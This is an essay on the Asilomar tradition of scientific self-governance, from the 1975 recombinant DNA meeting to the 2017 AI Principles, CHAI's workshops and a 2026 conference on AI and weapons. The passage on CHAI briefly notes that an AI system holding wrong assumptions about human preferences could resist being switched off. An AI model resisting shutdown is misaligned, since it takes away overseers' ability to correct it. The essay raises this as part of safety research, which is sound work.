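The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles in three groups. The first five, on research, include a call to fund work on making AI beneficial. The next thirteen, on ethics and values, cover topics such as privacy, responsibility, and whether people can find out why a system caused harm. The last five are about longer-term issues.

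Several of them bear directly on advanced AI:

- **Race Avoidance:** Competing developers should work together so that none of them resorts to "corner-cutting on safety standards".
- **Recursive Self-Improvement:** Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".
- **Common Good:** Developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ideals and "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization".

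The principle on self-improvement addresses the kind of danger that most concerned the biologists, an experiment whose products might spread out of control. Unlike the 1975 statement, it does not specify any precautions, so an AI developer cannot learn from it which measures count as strict or when a system has become dangerous enough to need them.

### Signatures and official support

By the end of January 2017 more than 1,500 people had signed, according to CSER, a center at Cambridge that studies risks to human survival. The total later reached 5,720, including almost 1,800 AI researchers. Hassabis, Musk, Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking were among the signers.

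On 30 August 2018, California's legislature adopted a resolution, ACR 215, supporting the principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. Nobody in either house voted against it. Assemblyman Kevin Kiley, who led the effort, said it would strengthen the state's competitive edge in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic, but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

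In 2023 legislators considered a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, which AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists as adopted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) noted that six years amounted to "several lifetimes" in technology, but found the principles as relevant as ever. They had lasted partly because they were so general. No organization registered support or opposition to the resolution. Bills with practical consequences did worse that year. A Senate committee held back a proposal for a state office to guide government use of AI, and an Assembly committee held back a bill to regulate automated decision tools.

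### Criticism from inside and outside

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, was a participant who signed the principles and one of their most useful critics. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, why he had signed. Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE had already published their own principles, and he thought the institute had combined the best of them in something like a meta-analysis. He considered the result ambitious and headed in the right direction, but said it would take work to clarify.

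His main example was the principle that efforts to reduce a risk should be "commensurate with their expected impact". An expected-value calculation multiplies the harm by its probability. Lin imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had a 0.000001 percent chance of happening. The harm is so large that the product may still exceed that of much more likely dangers, so planners relying on this calculation could spend nearly everything on a remote possibility, while those who consider only the probability may ignore it. The principle does not settle which approach is right.

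Lin also asked who was supposed to benefit from "beneficial" AI, since most decisions help some people at the expense of others. He worried that engineers would add up gains and losses without noticing that they had adopted a moral theory that can justify severely harming a few people to make many happier.

Lin doubted that the principles would be easy to enforce, because AI had no single profession to enforce them. Doctors and architects need training and licenses, but anyone who can write code can work on AI. He thought avoiding a race would first require a shared culture, which would be hard to build among programmers, roboticists and data scientists with little in common. He considered norms "much better than nothing" but thought they would not stop many people from doing bad things.

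Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the trust that such vague wording requires. In SSEC's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems*, he used the example of the principle that control of advanced AI should improve the processes on which a healthy society depends. People disagree about what a healthy society is. Hibbard argued that unless developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work, the public has to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles reasonably, and that such trust has gone wrong many times before.

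The same elites had largely written the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* calls the institute's conferences "invite-only". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, told Gizmodo that the organizers wanted a very diverse set of participants but also wanted to rely on developers who understood what they were building. This is a fair reason to invite developers, but it does not address the complaint about who was missing. Alexander noted that most participants were American or European and lacked the contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers that they would need to head off an international race.

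The organizers had a better answer to the charge that the principles were weak. They had offered the principles as material for discussion and as "aspirational goals", never as rules.

### The record by 2026

Race Avoidance is hard to test because it does not define a safety standard or name anyone to judge whether a company has cut corners. The institute's later campaigns suggest that it did not think voluntary cooperation was working. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter has 31,810 signatures, over five times as many as the principles. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not commit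 them to any precaution.

Companies went on building more powerful systems. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute led its newsletter with the alarm in Washington, on Wall Street and in Westminster over Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken on two panels at Asilomar in 2017 about what could go wrong with advanced AI and how to prevent it. By July the institute was reporting AI companies' views on a pause, so the companies were at least discussing the kind of cooperation described in the principle.

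Another principle is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". Governments, which have more power over this than companies do, have moved slowly. Lin was encouraged that the United Nations had decided in December 2016 to hold formal meetings on whether to regulate such weapons. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still urging countries to start negotiating a binding agreement.

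The institute has since taken a stricter position than the Common Good principle, which allows someone to build superintelligence if all humanity benefits. In September 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It also moved from seeking voluntary commitments to seeking legislation. After an ultimatum from the US Department of War in February 2026, Max Tegmark, another of the institute's founders, said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write such limits into law.

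### The Berkeley workshops

CHAI has used Asilomar more quietly. Russell founded the center in 2016 to develop AI systems that remain under human control even if they become better than people at making decisions. Designers usually give a machine a fixed objective. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) proposed that the machine should instead try to satisfy human preferences, remain uncertain what they are, and treat human behavior as evidence about them.

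This gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. If it thinks the person reaching for the switch may know better than it does what people want, being switched off could serve its own objective. The center acknowledges that a machine that starts from wrong assumptions could still resist, because it may become certain that it already knows what people want.

CHAI's first workshop, in May 2017, had 30 participants. Attendance rose to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic forced the workshop online. The 2021 workshop was also online. CHAI met at Asilomar in June 2022, with nearly 145 people, and again in 2023, with nearly 200. CHAI (2024) reported that the third Asilomar workshop had more than 200 participants, a record at the time, and over 60 speakers and panelists.

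The center invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth workshop, on 4–7 June 2026. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) describes the venue as a "retreat-style setting". Discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Until at least 2020, the organizers chose guests mainly on the recommendation of past participants. In 2026, anyone could also submit a research poster, and each accepted poster came with a place at the workshop. The suggested topics ranged from AI governance to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as intended.

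Russell's 2020 report quotes Berg's advice that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". But the quotation is in a section on public awareness, and the report does not connect it with the workshops. It describes their purpose as bringing together people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI, along with some newcomers. In the organizers' own survey, a little over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work, but that year's workshop was not held at Asilomar.

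The center's announcements present the grounds as a place to eat, sleep and talk, with beach walks and bonfires in the evenings. CHAI's *7th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2023) told guests arriving by bus from Berkeley to collect their room keys in the chapel. The instructions cover keys, luggage and conference materials but don't mention that the biologists met in the chapel in 1975.

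## Is the 1975 meeting a sound model for governing later technologies?

For many people, the word "Asilomar" now means the 1975 meeting. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, called it a byword for scientists reaching agreement on a difficult subject. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) noted occasional calls for "another Asilomar" on synthetic biology, nanotechnology and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Whether such a meeting would help with AI depends on how well the first one worked and how much AI has in common with recombinant DNA.

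### The case for the model

The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall called the meeting's outcome a "remarkable success story" in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025). By their account, biologists had never before agreed not to do certain experiments. The scientists acted without waiting for an accident, and the NIH turned their advice into guidelines that it could relax or tighten as it learned more. Research resumed, and human insulin, new vaccines and pest-resistant crops followed. Defenders usually add that the scientists earned the public's trust by taking responsibility for their own work.

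Recombinant DNA research also has a good safety record. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Berg's 2008 statement that researchers had done countless recombinant DNA experiments over 33 years "without reported incident". It uses the meeting as evidence that AI research could continue under careful controls without losing its benefits.

It is harder to know how much credit the rules deserve. Imperiale and Casadevall themselves think the early fears were greatly overstated. If most of the experiments were harmless, there would have been few accidents under any rules. The biologists could not have known this in 1975, so their caution was reasonable. But their record does not show that the same procedure would work for a technology that is dangerous. The biologists did not always follow the rules, either. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, researchers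 at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them during the race to clone the insulin gene.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, asked whether scientists can regulate themselves effectively. Several then-recent events, including incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, suggested that they could not, but Baskin and colleagues concluded from the history of the first NIH guidelines that self-regulation was feasible. In that case, however, a government agency backed the scientists.

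### What the agenda left out

The historian Charles Weiner thought the 1975 agenda was too narrow. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) quotes his remark that the participants concentrated on the safety of their new tools, "on the means, not the ends". The participants excluded human genetic change and possible abuses of the research. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained about this in 1975, according to *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025). He pointed out that nobody had explicitly considered whether the work might lead to genetic engineering of the world's plants and animals, and eventually of people.

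Some of the narrowness was deliberate. In 1974 Baltimore told a group at MIT that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too constricting. In an email quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, the historian Susan Wright argued that the meeting's purpose was to support an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary controls. On her account, Berg's committee therefore had to keep out questions about military, industrial and medical uses.

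The best reply is that a broader meeting would probably have failed. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) excerpts an article by a participant in the 1975 meeting, who recalled a later consensus that the meeting had succeeded only because the organizers limited it to safety. Other bodies could take up the remaining questions, and some did. *Governing with public engagement* describes how the rules that followed the meeting set a precedent for public review of new uses of gene transfer in people. In 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics distinguished genetic changes to a patient's body from those that children would inherit.

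The results were much worse in agriculture. Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the participants thought mainly about organisms escaping from a laboratory and did not consider deliberate release, because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably. American regulators later approved genetically modified crops with little public notice, and activists had to sue to make the regulators comply with existing environmental law. Opponents elsewhere destroyed test plots and boycotted the products. Jasanoff and her co-authors saw these disputes as the public reopening questions that the scientists had closed.

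Nobody can show that a broader discussion in 1975 would have prevented all this. But an organizer who wants to copy the narrow agenda should know who will deal with the excluded questions, and when.

### Whether the public followed

The historian of science Hurlbut (2025) makes a more general criticism in *Taking responsibility*. He thinks the meeting's real legacy was an approach to self-regulation rather than any specific rule. Under this approach, scientists decide which risks matter and how to control them, and expect the public to accept the result. He thinks this may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". Around the time of the meeting, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

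Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, support Hurlbut's point about distrust but complicate the rest of his account. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA work in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester's sign that read "No recombination without representation!" According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the city council used its public health powers to halt all such work in Cambridge for three months. It also appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighborhood leaders. In January 1977 the board recommended precautions beyond those in the NIH guidelines.

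Cambridge and dozens of nearby communities went on to pass their own regulations, ninety by 2024. The claim in the National Library of Medicine's history that no legal controls passed at any level is therefore wrong. The local rules mattered most for private companies, which did not receive NIH grants and so did not have to follow the federal guidelines. Imperiale and Casadevall note that companies followed them voluntarily, but cities could require compliance. In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. Biogen was negotiating with the city over a new plant at the time, and its president took water samples from the sewers and answered officials' questions.

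Scheffler found that companies came to prefer places with clear rules, because they could invest there without fearing a sudden public revolt. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Given this history, Baltimore's fear that government would restrict research too much looks exaggerated, as does the idea that the public simply deferred to the experts. However, residents got their say through a city council, not the 1975 meeting.

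### Patents, weapons and competing memories

According to Matthew Cobb, a zoologist and historian of genetics, most participants did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, three months before the meeting. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, wrote that Berg was horrified when he found out a few weeks before the meeting. Berg kept quiet because he feared the meeting would look like a scheme to end the moratorium so that the inventors could get rich. The patent eventually earned about $255 million.

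Berg's silence about the patent kept participants from considering a conflict of interest that many would have wanted to discuss, but it does not make the meeting a fraud. Participants who had never heard of the patent could not have voted to protect it, Berg had not invented the technique, and Cohen, who had, voted against the final statement.

The organizers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, arguing that a 1972 treaty already covered them. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but had recently begun a secret weapons program, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. A discussion would hardly have stopped a government willing to break a treaty, but it might have made the other scientists less confident that the treaty had settled the matter.

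Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, has identified three competing accounts of the 1975 meeting (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless interruption of science, and others as an elite's attempt to escape regulation. People who ask for "another Asilomar" may therefore want quite different things. Campos suggested a fourth meaning, a "spirit of Asilomar" that involves people coming together face to face. This avoids the dispute over the history, but it would fit almost any conference.

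### The anniversary summit of 2025

Campos and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, brought about 300 people from six continents to Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025. They aimed to correct many of the 1975 meeting's omissions. Participants included social scientists, Indigenous people, artists, and campaigners for and against genetically modified crops, and about a fifth were younger researchers. Recordings of the 1975 debates played in the chapel.

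The program covered weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and the public's role. One much-discussed danger was "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. People and animals might have no defense against them.

Cobb, who attended, thought that with so many interests and no dominant issue, a single debate like the one in 1975 was impossible. Instead, participants drafted statements and discussed them online after the summit. The organizers called these "entreaties" so that people could support them without agreeing with every detail, and published any that at least 10 percent of the attendees, about 30 people, would sign. Twenty-seven qualified. The Future of Life Institute had required 90 percent support for each of its principles in 2017. Under the 10 percent rule, two contradictory entreaties could both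 be published, and readers cannot tell what the other 270 attendees thought.

Several entreaties are fairly specific. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes one proposing "data access levels" for AI models used in biology, based on laboratory safety levels. Its drafters admitted that such levels would not be enough on their own. Participants had discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user had put the viral data back and posted the new version online.

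Naomi Kosmehl of Save Our Seeds, a group critical of genetic engineering, attended as one of the younger participants. Kosmehl (2025) wrote in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* that the common theme was the public's lack of trust in biotechnology, and that nobody asked why people had lost that trust. Some working groups turned into discussions of public relations. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". When someone suggested refusing money from the US military's research agency, another participant replied that they would have no projects left.

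Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had also attended in 1975, thought the first meeting "was really good" but was disappointed that the new one had no clear agenda. Cobb was more forgiving and saw the entreaties as a beginning. But he listed serious subjects that participants hardly discussed, including human genetic engineering and "gain of function" experiments, in which virologists study how viruses might become more dangerous. The organizers had specifically raised gain of function, so inviting more people and listing more topics did not guarantee that participants would discuss them.

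Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) offers a different explanation of why the 2025 summit had less effect. In 1975 the scientists committed themselves to precautions, and the NIH could turn that commitment into official rules. The people who signed an entreaty only asked others to act, so regulators had no commitment to make official. This is partly right, but regulators can adopt a good proposal whether or not the people who made it have promised to follow it. In 1975 the NIH took over a set of precautions matched to types of experiment, and a regulator could do the same with data access levels. The larger difference is that no agency was waiting for the entreaties.

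### The 2026 conference on AI and weapons

On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research center in neighboring Monterey, held a conference at Asilomar on how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons. Berg's committee had excluded biological weapons from the 1975 meeting. The center's own report, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), gives the attendance as over 100, including staff of AI companies, foreign ministries and US national laboratories.

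The organizers were open about wanting the association. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that "the setting was fitting" because of the site's long connection with efforts to govern powerful technologies. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) wrote in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that they were deliberately invoking "a tradition of scientific self-governance". They thought later gatherings had helped make the name Asilomar synonymous with scientists facing the social consequences of their work. Convenience may have helped too, since the center is a short drive away.

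The main sessions were in the chapel, according to the program, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Speakers included Richard Johnson of OpenAI and Paige Kunkle of Google DeepMind, and one discussion question was whether the industry could regulate itself. Small groups could also discuss guiding principles "if time permits".

In June, the five organizers published Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. In brief, the seven principles are:

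1. AI must protect human survival by strengthening the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons.
2. People must keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.
3. AI governance must help prevent the spread of weapons and reduce the danger of escalation.
4. AI developers must assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks grow.
5. Inspectors who use AI to monitor nuclear and biological activities must keep to existing standards of evidence and accountability.
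6. Governance must include countries around the world.
7. AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The organizers, acting as the conference secretariat, adopted the principles based on the discussions. The participants did not vote on them, so their support is harder to judge than in 1975 or 2017. Parts of the text are more specific than the Asilomar AI Principles. The second principle, for example, says that governments should introduce new nuclear command systems only if the systems have been shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use. The fourth, however, does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

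The conference began a continuing series of meetings that its organizers call the Asilomar process. They reason that an AI company may be the first to notice a new capability, but that weapons specialists have to judge whether it creates a real danger. They plan a second conference for April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and several governments have endorsed the process, but they do not name them.

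They also acknowledge that the next phase must reach people who are not already convinced, and that a process led mainly by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. A series of meetings suits these aims better than a single one. Jasanoff and her co-authors had recommended something similar, because people need to reconsider how they first framed a problem as they gain experience.

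### How AI differs from recombinant DNA

Imperiale admires the 1975 meeting but finds it hard to imagine another like it, even in biology. He told NPR, in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), that only "a very tiny number of people" did this work then, whereas the tools are now cheap and widely available. AI is even more widespread. But only a few companies build the most powerful systems, and their staff would fit easily into the chapel. They could agree on what to test before releasing a system, but they could not control what everyone else does with models that are already public, as the case of Evo 2 shows.

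The biologists worked mostly in universities on public grants, whereas companies now develop the leading AI systems and need to earn money from them. Cobb argues that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality, and that for AI it is already too late to do much. Herzog and colleagues are less pessimistic, noting that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview the day before their conference because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. But they think the industry has often stopped short of restricting its valuable products. This weakens the precedent for letting experts set their own limits, but not the case for rules, since Boston's biotechnology companies grew up under them.

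Competition is a further obstacle. Biologists in rival laboratories observed the moratorium of 1974, and leaders of rival AI companies can also agree that they should slow down. In September 2026 Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call to do so (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But far more money is at stake in AI, so each company would want proof that the others were complying.

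Governments are harder to restrain, because AI has both military and civilian uses and outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. Governments also cannot rely on existing treaties. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. That spring, countries reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document, after negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft. The 1975 meeting offers little guidance, since its organizers left weapons to a treaty that the Soviet Union was already preparing to violate.

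AI also has no equivalent of the NIH and its grants, so an agreement among AI developers would need another means of enforcement, probably law. Cambridge is a better precedent for this than the vote at Asilomar, because the city's rules bound private companies. But Biogen needed a particular building, with permits and drains that the city could inspect. An AI company can serve customers in Cambridge from computers almost anywhere, so most of the enforcement would fall to national governments and agreements between them.
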